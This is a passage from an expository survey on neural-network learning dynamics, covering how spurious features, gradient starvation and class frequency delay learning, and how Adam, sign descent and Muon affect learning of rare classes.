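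Jain and colleagues checked whether the crossings depend on the squared loss. They trained two-layer networks on their synthetic data with the two-class cross-entropy, and the preference again changed twice, in both the losses and the error rates. When they added weight decay, the final preference was for the higher-variance group instead. They also trained only a new final layer on top of a pretrained network, using photographs of celebrities and again cross-entropy. The group with the higher accuracy changed during training for some pairs of attributes, such as predicting whether a person is young with groups defined by blond hair, but not for several others.

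## Spurious features in neural networks

In the linear model, the core and spurious features were both inputs, and training only had to find a coefficient for each. A neural network has to construct its features first. No single pixel shows whether a bird is a waterbird, so hidden units must learn to combine many pixels. The example weights follow the same formula as before, but they now multiply a gradient that depends on what the hidden units already detect. A unit often learns a feature faster if it already responds to it slightly, so a small early advantage for one feature can become large.

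The simplest network of this kind is a two-layer ReLU network. Each hidden neuron has a vector of input coefficients w and one output coefficient a. It computes max(0, w·x), where w·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their coefficients. The score f(x) is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its neuron's a. A neuron is active on an example if w·x is positive, and only those examples contribute to its gradient. With s for the example weight, let

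D = (1/n) × [the sum of s y x over the examples on which the neuron is active]

Under gradient flow, the neuron then changes at the rates

w' = a D

a' = w·D

### Neurons turn before they grow

Suppose all coefficients start at a small scale θ. The scores are then tiny, so every example weight is close to one half, and D depends only on which examples activate the neuron. The vector w changes at the rate a D. Since a is about as large as w, w can turn to a new direction in a time of about 1/|D|, however small θ is. The neuron takes about ln(1/θ)/|D| to grow large enough to affect the score, which is about 7/|D| for a θ of one thousandth and 14/|D| for one millionth. The neurons' directions therefore settle while the network's output is still close to zero.

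Maennel and colleagues described this early alignment in 2018 for vanishingly small starting values. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves it for small but finite ones, under a class of losses that includes the logistic and the squared loss. After a time proportional to ln(1/θ), nearly every neuron is either inactive on the whole training set or points almost exactly along or against one of a few special directions. A direction is special if the examples that activate a neuron pointing along it have a D with that same direction. Complete analyses of particular datasets have mostly found only one or two special directions. The theorem does not cover neurons that start almost exactly opposed to their own D, and its main version excludes datasets where neurons can stall at a saddle point between two directions.

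*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2024) describes how neurons align in classification with the logistic loss. A neuron with a positive output coefficient turns toward the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones that do. It ends up either active on all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, or inactive on every example. The proof requires any two examples with the same label to be positively correlated and any two with different labels to be negatively correlated. A strong spurious feature violates this condition. In the four-point dataset, a majority and a minority example with the same label have the inner product 1 - B², which is positive only if the spurious feature is smaller than the core feature.

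The minority group contributes to D only in proportion to its size, as it did in the first updates of the linear model. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not change this. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) shows that with n examples in d dimensions, averages like D differ from their infinite-data values by an amount of order √(d ln(n)/n). With a large dataset, the neurons therefore turn towards nearly the same directions as they would with infinite data, and a minority group that makes up 5 per cent of the examples still has only 5 per cent of the weight in D.

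Neurons that align early in training do not always separate again later. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) construct a regression problem with three data points that a network with two neurons can fit exactly. When the initial weights are small enough, however, a network of any width converges to the least-squares linear fit, which misses the points. All the neurons that matter have aligned with a single direction, and later training does not separate them. The example shows that even a large network can lose variety among its neurons early in training. It uses the squared loss, so it does not prove that the same thing happens in classification.

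### Growth that feeds on itself

Early alignment concerns the directions of neurons. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses how fast two features grow along those directions in a small convolutional network. Each input consists of three patches in arbitrary order. One holds the core feature, a fixed direction multiplied by the label and a strength β_c. Another holds the spurious feature, with strength β_s and a sign that agrees with the label for a fraction p of the examples (alpha in the paper). The third is random noise. The network applies a set of filters to every patch, cubes each response and adds up the results, so the order of the patches doesn't matter.

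Let w_core and w_sp be a filter's responses to the two feature directions. Leaving out the noise, which would make the weights differ within a group, gradient flow gives

w_core' = 3 β_c³ [p s_maj + (1-p) s_min] w_core²

w_sp' = 3 β_s³ [p s_maj - (1-p) s_min] w_sp²

The brackets are the same as in the linear model, but with cubic units the strengths are cubed, and each response's rate of change is also proportional to the square of that response.

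Because each response grows in proportion to its own square, the two responses grow far more unevenly than in the linear model. With p = 0.95, β_c = 1, β_s = 2, both responses starting at 0.01, and the example weights held at one half, the growth rates are 1.5 w_core² for the core response and 10.8 w_sp² for the spurious one. An equation of the form w' = A w² has the solution 1/w = 1/w(0) - At, so the spurious response reaches 0.5 at t = 9.1, when the majority margin is about one. By then, the core response has risen only from 0.010 to 0.0116. In the linear model with the same proportions and strengths, the core coefficient was more than half as large as the spurious one throughout the early updates.

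Once the spurious response is large, the loss gives the majority examples less weight and learning slows. If the spurious response settles where the two groups' gradients cancel, the average example weight is only 0.095, and the core response would need about 300 more units of time to become large. In this noise-free sketch, the network still learns the core feature, but takes about 30 times as long as it does to learn the spurious one.

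Deng and colleagues conclude that the spurious feature wins if

β_c³ < β_s³ (2p - 1)

At p = 0.95, the spurious feature only has to be 4 per cent stronger than the core feature. At p = 0.6, it has to be 1.7 times as strong. In a balanced dataset, the right-hand side is zero, so the spurious feature has no initial advantage. Their training method, progressive data expansion, is based on this idea. They find that if the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first even when the groups are very unequal.

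Their theorem covers training up to the point where the spurious response becomes large. With high probability, the core response is still about as small then as it was at the start, so the network classifies the majority correctly and the minority wrongly. In a simulation with p = 0.98 and a stronger spurious feature, the trained network had an average test accuracy of 97.7 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of zero. When they made the core feature the stronger one and kept p at 0.98, the network learned the core feature.

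The inequality is only approximate. A response takes time 1/(A w(0)) to become large, so a filter that happens to start with twice the response to the core feature can make up for a growth rate half as large. Deng and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming a much wider gap than the inequality requires, with β_c³ shrinking towards zero as the dimension grows while β_s³(2p - 1) stays fixed. When the two sides of the inequality are close, the outcome should depend on the random starting values.

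### XOR with a linear shortcut

In the cubic network, the two features have the same form and differ only in strength and reliability. Real shortcuts are often simpler than the features they displace, as a background colour is simpler than a bird's shape. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a shortcut that is simpler than the core feature, which cannot be determined from any single input coordinate.

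Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or -1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and -1 if they are equal. The third number is the spurious feature. It equals the label in a fraction 1 - λ of the examples, the majority, and has the opposite sign in the remaining fraction λ, the minority. All other numbers are random. A two-layer ReLU network with four neurons can represent XOR exactly, but a linear model cannot.

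The average of y x over the whole dataset is zero in the first two coordinates, because neither alone is correlated with the label, and 1 - 2λ in the third. The core feature can affect a neuron's updates only through examples on which the first two coordinates decide whether the neuron is active. At the start of training, when hundreds of random coordinates may also influence activation, about 1/√d of the examples are of this kind.

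LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers together with the logistic loss. They use online stochastic gradient descent, which draws new examples at every step, so the network cannot lower its loss by memorising minority examples through their noise, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did. Every neuron starts with an input vector of length θ and an output coefficient of +θ or -θ.

### Three phases

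LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases. The step counts below are for d = 100, a learning rate η of 0.05 and θ = 0.01. They mainly show the phases' relative lengths, because the formulas for those lengths hold only up to constant factors.

| Phase | Length in steps | Example | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(ln d / d) / η | 4 | Each neuron's spurious coefficient takes the sign of its output coefficient |
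| Ib | ln(ln d) / η | 30 | The spurious coefficients grow exponentially and exceed all others |
| II | [ln d / ln(ln d) + ln(1/θ)] / η | 150 | The spurious coefficients grow more slowly, and the core feature stays suppressed |

Phase Ia is short because a neuron's spurious coefficient starts small, at about θ/√d, while each update moves it by about ηθ. If the coefficient has the wrong sign, a few updates flip it. After that, neurons with a positive output coefficient respond to a third coordinate of +1 and those with a negative one respond to -1, so all neurons push the score in the direction of the spurious feature.

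In Phase Ib, the example weights are still near one half. The size of the spurious coefficient, |w_sp|, increases at each step by roughly η(|w_sp| + θ). The size of the core part of w increases by at most about η times its current size, plus a term of order ηθ/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Both can grow exponentially at similar rates, so the core feature is not yet suppressed. The spurious coefficient gets ahead because its additive term is about √d times larger. By the end of the phase, the sign of the score equals the third coordinate on nearly every input.

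The example weights begin to matter in Phase II. A neuron's input and output coefficients stay about equal in size, so its contribution to the score is roughly the square of its spurious coefficient. Averaged over the neurons, these squares give a single number g, and the score is close to g times the third coordinate. Majority examples therefore have margins near g and minority examples margins near -g, which LaBonte and Muthukumar call "equal and opposite". The weights are sigmoid(-g) and sigmoid(g), and the net pull on the spurious coefficient is

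(1-λ) sigmoid(-g) - λ sigmoid(g) = 1 - λ - sigmoid(g)

The spurious coefficient changes at each step by about η w_sp times this factor. When g is near zero, the factor is ½ - λ and the coefficient grows exponentially. At g = 3 and a very small λ, the factor has dropped to 0.05.

The gradient toward the core feature shrinks for two reasons. First, majority examples have weights of about exp(-g), and the minority examples, whose weights are near one, are very few. Second, the inputs (1, -1) and (-1, 1) have the same label, and a hidden neuron can learn about XOR by responding to one and ignoring the other. Once the third coordinate determines whether the neuron is active, the neuron responds to both, and their effects on the core coefficients nearly cancel. LaBonte and Muthukumar bound the contributions in both cases by terms that shrink exponentially in the square of the spurious coefficient.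 Over the whole phase, the core part of each neuron grows by no more than a logarithmic factor.

### What the theorem covers

The main theorem states that after about ln(d)/η steps, or slightly fewer if θ is not too small, the network classifies nearly all majority examples correctly and misclassifies nearly all minority examples. Both error terms shrink faster than a fixed power of 1/d. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that, without a spurious feature, the same kind of network learns XOR within about this many steps, from a number of examples proportional to d up to logarithmic factors. The spurious feature therefore makes the network fail on minority examples after training that would otherwise be enough to learn the rule.

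The result requires the minority fraction λ to be far below 1/ln d, so λ must shrink towards zero as the dimension d grows. For an image of 150,000 numbers, 1/ln d is 0.084. The 5 per cent minority in Waterbirds is below that value but not far below it, and a fixed 5 per cent violates the condition for large enough d.

The condition comes from the example weights. Phase II ends when the margin g reaches about ln(ln d), where a majority example has a weight of about 1/ln d. If λ is far smaller than 1/ln d, the minority group still has far less than half of the total weight, and the spurious coefficient is still growing. The theorem therefore stops before the stage at which the minority's share of the weight reached half in the linear model. It proves that the network learns the spurious feature first and the core feature late, but not that it never learns the core feature.

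The proof also depends on inputs of +1 and -1, one core feature and one spurious feature, and a two-layer network. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect extending it to three or more layers to be hard.

### A minority of fixed size

If λ stays constant, the factor 1 - λ - sigmoid(g) reaches zero at

g = ln((1-λ)/λ)

At this balance point, the two groups' gradients on the spurious coefficient cancel. For λ = 0.05, g is ln 19 = 2.94, and the network gives the label suggested by the spurious feature a probability of 0.95, which is how often that feature is right. In the linear model with features of equal size, the spurious feature's contribution to the score settled at half of g, because the core feature had already raised the margins of both groups.

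While the two pulls on the spurious coefficient cancel, the pulls on the core feature still add up. To estimate how long the core feature needs, LaBonte and Muthukumar reduce the network to a single neuron. Let c be the size of its core part and u the size of its spurious part, which is also the size of its output coefficient. They set the majority margin to u(c + u) and the minority margin to u(c - u), and assume

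c' = u² [(1-λ) s_maj + λ s_min] c

u' = u [(1-λ) s_maj - λ s_min]

If c is zero, u² moves steadily to the balance value ln((1-λ)/λ). There the majority examples have weight λ and the minority examples weight 1 - λ, so each group contributes λ(1-λ) to the average weight. As long as c is too small to affect the margins, it grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1-λ) ln((1-λ)/λ)

The core part catches up with the spurious part after a time ln(u/c)/R, where u and c are the sizes of the spurious and core parts at the start of this stage. The table gives the results for a core part that starts at 0.01. Time is again the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

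| Minority fraction λ | Margin at balance | Average example weight | Growth rate R | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.095 | 0.28 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.020 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 404 |

Reducing the minority from 5 per cent to 1 per cent roughly triples the delay, mainly because less weight remains to drive learning. At the balance point, the average weight is about a fifth of its initial value for λ = 0.05 and a twenty-fifth for λ = 0.01. The starting size of the core part matters much less, because the delay depends on it only through its logarithm. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 would add 8 units to the crossing time for λ = 0.05.

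These times are measured from the balance point, which the neuron first has to reach. If its spurious part also starts at 0.01, reaching that point takes on the order of 11 more units for λ = 0.05. The calculation also leaves out the growing core part's effect on the margins, which becomes important only shortly before the crossing. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate that this omission shifts the result by a constant that does not depend on the starting size.

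### Simulations in which the network learns XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar compared these ideas with simulations of a network of ten neurons, using d = 100, a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000 examples. With a small λ, the core feature stayed suppressed, as in the theorem. With a large enough λ, several neurons began to learn it around step 500, or time 25. In similar runs with 50 neurons, the average margins of the two groups were equal and opposite only for small λ. For larger λ, the minority margin eventually became positive, and the network classified both groups perfectly.

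The network retained the spurious feature even in these successful runs. Its neurons separated into two sets, one with large core coefficients and small spurious ones, and one with the reverse. The first set contained more neurons when λ was larger. If this also happens in larger networks, retraining only the output coefficients could make the prediction depend less on the spurious neurons and more on the core neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar see this as support for Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the final layer. They also point out that Just Train Twice, which uses the errors of an early model to find minority examples, should not stop training that model before the end of Phase I.

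The simulations only partly match the one-neuron calculation. In that calculation, a single neuron carries both features and replaces one with the other, while in the simulated networks different neurons carry them. The crossing times therefore show roughly how the delay depends on λ, but they do not predict it for a particular network.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also give two explanations for why the spurious coefficients fall after their initial rise, and the two are hard to reconcile. They first argue informally that the coefficients overshoot the balance point and then shrink. But in the one-neuron model without a core feature, the coefficients approach the balance point steadily and never overshoot. The second explanation is more convincing. The growing core feature raises both groups' margins, and the majority loses more total weight because it is larger, which shifts the balance toward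 smaller spurious coefficients. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe their evidence for constant λ as preliminary and leave a full analysis of many neurons open.

### Gradient starvation

In all these models, learning one feature reduces the gradient that remains for another. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They described it for features that differ in how often they occur, where no minority group contradicts either feature.

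In their example, every member of one class has feature 1, and a fraction q also has feature 2. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the first. They train a two-layer ReLU network until it gives every member of the class a probability of at least 1 - δ, and then test it on an input that has only feature 2. They prove that the score for this input is at most q times the score for feature 1 alone, which is ln((1-δ)/δ). If feature 2 occurs in a tenth of the class and training continues to a confidence of 99.99 per cent, the network's confidence on feature 2 alone is at most 72 per cent.

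Two effects lower the network's confidence on feature 2. The feature appears in fewer examples, and those examples also contain feature 1, so they have the largest margins and the smallest weights. The theorem does not separate these effects. If all weights stayed at one half, feature 2 would still receive only q times as much gradient as feature 1, and the network's confidence on it would be exactly the bound of 72 per cent. Solving the equations for features of unit length and a start near zero gives about 68 per cent. In this example, most of the shortfall comes from feature 2's lower frequency, and the shrinking weights account for about four percentage points. The share due to shrinking weights grows if training continues.

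They also trained a standard deep network on photographs of cats and dogs, after making all the dog pictures brighter and all the cat pictures darker. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set and on a test set modified in the same way. On unmodified test pictures, its accuracy was 43.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing. It had plainly relied on brightness. The experiment does not show how much of this was due to starvation, since brightness is also much easier to learn than the shape of an animal. The training set also had no minority group, so no example kept a high weight once the network had learned the shortcut.

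### The two-feature theorem

A later paper, *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and others, 2020), formally defines when one feature starves another. It treats the network as linear in its parameters, an approximation that becomes accurate for extremely wide networks whose parameters hardly move during training. The vectors y grad f(x) then keep their initial values throughout training. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, splits these vectors into independent features, each with its own strength. Each example contains a certain amount of each feature. The network's response to a feature is the sum of the examples' margins, each multiplied by the amount of the feature in that example. One feature starves another if increasing the strength of the first lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training.

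For training to have an end, the paper adds weight decay with a coefficient k. It then rewrites the loss on an example with margin m as the largest value, over all v between 0 and 1, of

H(v) - v m

where H(v) = -v ln v - (1-v) ln(1-v) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability v. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln((1-v)/v) = m, so the best v is 1/(1 + exp(m)). This auxiliary number, which optimisation theory calls a dual variable, is the example weight. At the optimum, the parameters, measured from their starting point, are

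(1/k) × [the sum of v y grad f(x) over all examples]

The trained network is thus a sum of its training examples' gradients, each multiplied by the example's final weight. An example whose weight has fallen almost to zero contributes almost nothing to the trained network.

The theorem concerns two features and two examples. Each example contains mostly one feature and a small amount of the other. If feature 1 is the stronger one, increasing its strength lowers the network's response to feature 2. Because the features are mixed, feature 1 raises the margins of both examples and so reduces both weights. If each example contained only its own feature, the features would not interact.

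The paper illustrates this with larger mixing amounts, 0.8 and 0.6. Feature 2 has strength 2, and the strength of feature 1 rises from 2 to 6. Solving the equations for k = 1, the response to feature 1 rises from 1.46 to 3.62, while the response to feature 2 falls from 0.21 to 0.16. The two example weights fall from 0.26 each to 0.06 and 0.09. Starvation does occur here but is moderate, since tripling the strength of feature 1 reduces the response to feature 2 by about a quarter.

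An experiment in the same paper shows a more complete failure. The data form two interlocking half-moons, one for each class, and the network has two layers and 500 hidden units. When no straight line separates the moons, the network learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line separates the classes with a margin of 0.1, the network uses almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passes very close to the data. Longer training does not restore the curve, and neither does weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation or a different optimiser.

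The theorem does not fully explain this picture. Its features are fixed at the start, whereas early alignment and the XOR phases depend on neurons that change what they detect. It also compares the end points of training under weight decay. The paper finds those end points with equations that follow a different path from gradient descent, so the theorem does not establish the order in which a network learns features or how long a delay lasts. The XOR analysis is a better guide to these questions. The paper's experiments, however, show the same tendency in ordinary networks that learn their features.

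### Starvation as regularisation

Starvation can also be useful. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why large networks generalise well, since a network that concentrates on frequent features ignores the peculiarities of individual examples. *Gradient Starvation* similarly conjectures that starvation may help when training and test data share the same dominant features, because many of the weaker features are noise and learning them could do more harm than good.

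The conjecture is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Boursier and Flammarion (2025) prove for one regression problem that a network trained on enough data ends up close to the least-squares solution and does not fit the noise in the labels, even if the network is large enough to fit every point. Failing to learn more is clearly an advantage here. But the loss is the squared error and the cause is early alignment, so the result is stronger evidence that simple solutions help in general than that the shrinking of logistic weights helps.

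One result in *Gradient Starvation* suggests that starvation may protect networks only slightly from overfitting on ordinary image data. A network trained on CIFAR-10 reached a test accuracy of 92.9 per cent with spectral decoupling, a penalty designed to counteract starvation, and 92.8 per cent without it. If starvation had been protecting the network from overfitting, reducing it should have lowered test accuracy. The starved features also seem to have been useful, since accuracy on test images altered slightly to provoke errors rose from 30.1 to 67.7 per cent with the penalty.

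## Rare classes are learned later

A model can be slow to learn a class just because the class is rare. In Waterbirds, the minority groups have a further difficulty, because a feature that predicts the right label for the majority predicts the wrong one for them. A rare species in a catalogue of a thousand may have no such conflict, and its pictures may be as easy to recognise as any others. The model still learns it late, because gradient descent follows an average over examples and few of those examples show the rare species.

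Let π be the fraction of training examples that belong to a class, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct label on those examples. Each example has a weight of 1 - p, so the class pushes up its score with strength π(1 - p). The weight cannot exceed one, so a class with π = 0.001 never pushes with a strength above 0.001. A class with π = 0.1 pushes harder than that until its p reaches 0.99. The rare class keeps its high weight for so long because the model learns it slowly, and the high weight does little to speed this up.

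### A learning curve for each class

*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting with K classes that differ only in frequency. In the simplest version, all examples of a class are the same unit vector, and the vectors of different classes are orthogonal. A linear model with one score per class starts at zero and follows gradient flow on the cross-entropy. Because the vectors are orthogonal, an update on one class doesn't change the scores for any other class's input, so each class has its own learning curve.

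On an input from a given class, the correct score rises at the rate π(1 - p). The K - 1 wrong scores stay equal to one another, and each falls at the rate π(1 - p)/(K - 1). The gap g between the correct score and a wrong one therefore grows at the rate

g' = (K/(K-1)) π (1-p)

The softmax turns this gap into the probability p = 1/(1 + (K-1) exp(-g)), whose slope with respect to g is p(1-p). Multiplying the two gives the equation for the learning curve:

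p' = (K/(K-1)) π p (1-p)²

One factor of 1 - p is the example weight, and the remaining p(1 - p) is the slope of the softmax. With K = 100, p starts at 0.01, so the weight is 0.99 but the slope is only about 0.01. The probability therefore changes slowly at first, despite the nearly full weight, and grows roughly exponentially at the rate π. As p approaches 1, both factors of 1 - p become small and progress slows again.

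The equation has an exact solution for the time at which p reaches a threshold c:

t(c) = ((K-1)/(Kπ)) × [ln(c/(1-c)) + 1/(1-c) + ln(K-1) - K/(K-1)]

This time is of order (ln K)/π for a fixed threshold and many classes, and about 5.5/π when K = 100 and the threshold is one half. The table compares a common class with a rare one.

| Probability of the correct class | Example weight | Time if π = 0.1 | Time if π = 0.001 |
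|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55 | 5,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 156 | 15,600 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1,070 | 107,000 |

When p reaches 0.5 for the common class, at t = 55, it has only risen from 0.01 to 0.0106 for the rare class. At that point a rare example has twice the weight of a common one, but the common examples together still push their class's score about 50 times as hard as the rare examples push theirs. The two pushes become equal only near t = 1,100, when p is 0.99 for the common class and 0.03 for the rare one.

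If each step uses one random example and the learning rate is 0.1, the predicted probability for either class reaches one half after about 55 examples of that class. The rare class takes longer because its examples arrive 100 times less often.

### The total loss

In language and many other kinds of data, class frequencies roughly follow a power law, with the i-th most common class having a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. Tsiolis and colleagues prove that when α is above 1, the total loss goes through three phases. The expressions below leave out constant factors.

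| Phase | Ends at about | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | ln K | ln K |
| Power law | K^α ln K | (ln K)^(2-1/α) / t^(1-1/α) |
| Convergence | never | K/t |

During the plateau, the model has not learned even the most frequent class. In the second phase, it has learned roughly the (t/ln K)^(1/α) most frequent classes, and nearly all of the loss comes from the rest. Each unlearned class still has a loss of order ln K, so the total loss falls as fast as the combined frequency of these classes. With α = 2, training time must quadruple for the loss to halve. The sum over classes is smooth, so the loss curve does not show the model learning them one after another.

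In the last phase, a class with frequency π has a weight of about 1/(πt). Multiplying the weight by the frequency gives about 1/t, so rare and common classes contribute equally to the loss. A constant term produces the same balance between group size and average weight at a minimum of the loss.

The loss follows a power law in the middle phase only if α is above 1. Word frequencies approximately follow Zipf's law, which is the case α = 1. In that case, rare classes make up so much of the data that the loss falls only logarithmically with time. For α below 1, the loss stays of order ln K until the model has learned a constant fraction of the classes.

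### Noise and real images

If the examples of a class scatter around its mean, an update on one example also changes the scores on examples of other classes, so the separate learning curves are no longer exact. Tsiolis and colleagues show that the model's coefficients grow at most linearly with time t. With noise of size σ, the disturbance therefore stays small until a time of order 1/σ, and until then the learning times and the three phases are the same as without noise.

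This guarantee holds only for a short time. For K = 100 and α = 2, it lasts long enough to cover the learning of every class only if σ is below about 0.00002, up to a constant factor. The theorem doesn't cover later times, but the ordering may still hold then. In simulations with 2,048 classes, the loss followed the noiseless curve for a while and then fell more slowly.

A test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, suggests that the ordering holds under broader conditions than the proof covers. Tsiolis and colleagues resampled the training images so that class frequencies followed power laws with α between 1.25 and 2. They trained a linear classifier for 500,000 steps on features from a pretrained network, and counted a class as learned once its average probability on test images stayed above 0.1. Among the classes learned within the run, more frequent ones were consistently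 learned before rarer ones.

The learning time grew as 1/π raised to a power between 1.16 and 1.18, while the theory predicts a power of 1. A class ten times rarer therefore took about 15 times as long to learn. Each image had only 512 features, so the means of 1,000 classes could not all be at right angles to each other. The resulting interference between classes may account for some of the extra delay.

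Such interference can also make the loss on a rare class rise before it falls. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give the first gradient descent step for a linear softmax model with K classes. This step changes a class's coefficients by the class's frequency times the average of its inputs, minus 1/K times the average of all inputs. If the two averages are similar, the step lowers the score of every class with a frequency below 1/K. In their experiments, the loss on rare classes rose at first.

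### The same order under squared loss

Classes are learned in order of frequency even without the cross-entropy loss. Tsiolis and colleagues analyze two versions of the squared loss for the noiseless model. In the first, a linear model without a softmax predicts 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Its score for the correct class reaches one half after a time of about 0.35/π. This time is still inversely proportional to the class's frequency π, but it no longer depends on the number of classes K, because learning is not slowed by a starting probability of 1/K.

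The second version applies the squared loss to the softmax probabilities. This adds a factor of about p(1 - p), the slope of the softmax, to the learning curve. In the cross-entropy, the logarithm cancels this factor. The factor is close to 1/K at the start, which raises the learning time from order (ln K)/π to order K/π. For K = 100, p takes about 113/π to reach one half, roughly 20 times as long as with the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy thus learns rare classes more slowly than plain regression does, but faster than the squared loss on softmax probabilities.

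### Adam and sign descent

Gradient descent applies one learning rate to all classes. A higher rate would speed up learning on the rare classes, but the most frequent class limits how high it can be. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with a separate quadratic loss for each class, multiplied by the class's frequency. In their example, training becomes unstable if the learning rate is much above 1/π, where π is the frequency of the most frequent class. If π is 0.1, the limit is about 10, and at that rate the error on a class with a frequency of 0.001 shrinks by 1 per cent per step.

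Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a parameter with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Sign descent is a simplified form of Adam that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount.

Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a language model, on Wikipedia articles. The classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), which the researchers sorted by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten. Rare tokens together make up a large part of the data, so learning each of them slowly keeps the average loss high. With only two classes in a ratio of 99 to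 1, by contrast, failing on the rare class affects just 1 per cent of the examples.

To check that class imbalance was the reason Adam outperformed gradient descent, researchers changed a task on which the two optimisers normally perform alike. They took handwritten digits in ten classes of about 5,000 images each and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each. The new images were copies of existing ones with a barcode in one corner. Half of the data then belonged to classes 1,000 times rarer than the original ones. Both optimisers brought the loss on the original digits to zero, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, while Adam learned them too.

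These runs computed each gradient on the full dataset, so random sampling of rare classes cannot explain the difference. On the last layer of a small transformer, dividing the whole gradient by its length helped less than using only the signs of its entries. The main difficulty is therefore that the gradients for different classes differ in size, and the overall shrinking of the gradient matters less. Giving rare classes a larger importance weight also helped gradient descent.

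Class imbalance slows gradient descent only if the examples of a class have something in common. A class with many examples is normally quick to learn because they push the same coefficients in the same direction. Kunstner and colleagues point out that when all examples are nearly at right angles to one another, gradient descent fits each one separately, at a speed that does not depend on its class.

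In the noiseless model with orthogonal classes, the loss on a class with frequency π provably falls as 1/(πt) under gradient flow but exponentially under sign descent, at a rate that does not depend on π. Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so the size of the update depends on neither the class's frequency nor the example weight. After time t, the correct score has risen by t and each wrong score has fallen by t. With 100 classes, every class therefore reaches a probability of one half at t = (ln 99)/2 = 2.3, whether its frequency is 0.1 or 0.001. Time here measures the distance each parameter has moved, so this number is not comparable with the 5.5/π for gradient flow.

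The proof assumes that each class's input lies along its own coordinate axis, which favours sign descent. Sign descent can also oscillate around a solution when the step size is fixed. Most of the measurements are of training loss, although the language model showed a similar pattern on held-out text.

*Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) studies a model that receives no input and learns only the overall frequencies of the tokens. Gradient descent is still slow on the rare tokens, and sign descent has faster proven convergence rates. With random batches, the bounds contain noise terms that can hide this advantage, though larger batches reduce these terms.

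In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) study a linear model that predicts each token from the previous one, trained with the squared loss. Under Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size, while for sign descent it grows only with the square root. Kunstner and Bach estimate that this makes sign descent about 100 times faster for common vocabulary sizes. If frequencies fall faster than under Zipf's law, gradient descent scales better than sign descent, and the number of steps it needs does not depend on vocabulary size. Sign descent therefore helps when rare classes together matter a great deal, but it is not faster in general.

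### Muon

In a real network, the direction that represents a class rarely lies along a single parameter, so each parameter's gradient mixes contributions from many classes in proportion to their frequencies, and the common classes determine most of the signs. Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this problem by treating a layer's parameters as a matrix. It splits the gradient matrix into orthogonal directions by singular value decomposition, sets their strengths to one, and takes a step along their sum. In practice, Muon uses a fast approximation and averages gradients over recent steps.

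*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses Muon without this averaging, in nearly the same model as Tsiolis and colleagues, with classes arranged in groups of equal frequency. The gradient is a sum with one term per class, and each term is the product of the class's frequency, its residual and a matrix that links its input to an output. When the groups are large, Muon gives every correct link almost the same step by setting the strengths to one. The loss on each class then falls roughly as K exp(-t), regardless of frequency. Sign descent can match this if the parameters are first rotated so that each class has its own axis, but the right rotation is normally unknown. In simulations with 100 classes, ordinary sign descent failed to learn the rare ones.

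In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on factual knowledge. They trained a language model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies in the training data followed a power law. Gradient descent with momentum, Adam and Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most frequent people. On the rarest, gradient descent did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did best.

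They also trained a model of this size on ordinary web text. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the attention layers' value and output matrices gave 3.59, and using it only for the query and key matrices gave 3.89. Earlier work had located much of a model's stored knowledge in the first of these groups, which fits the explanation in terms of rare facts. The losses alone do not establish that explanation, because they do not separate rare tokens from common ones.

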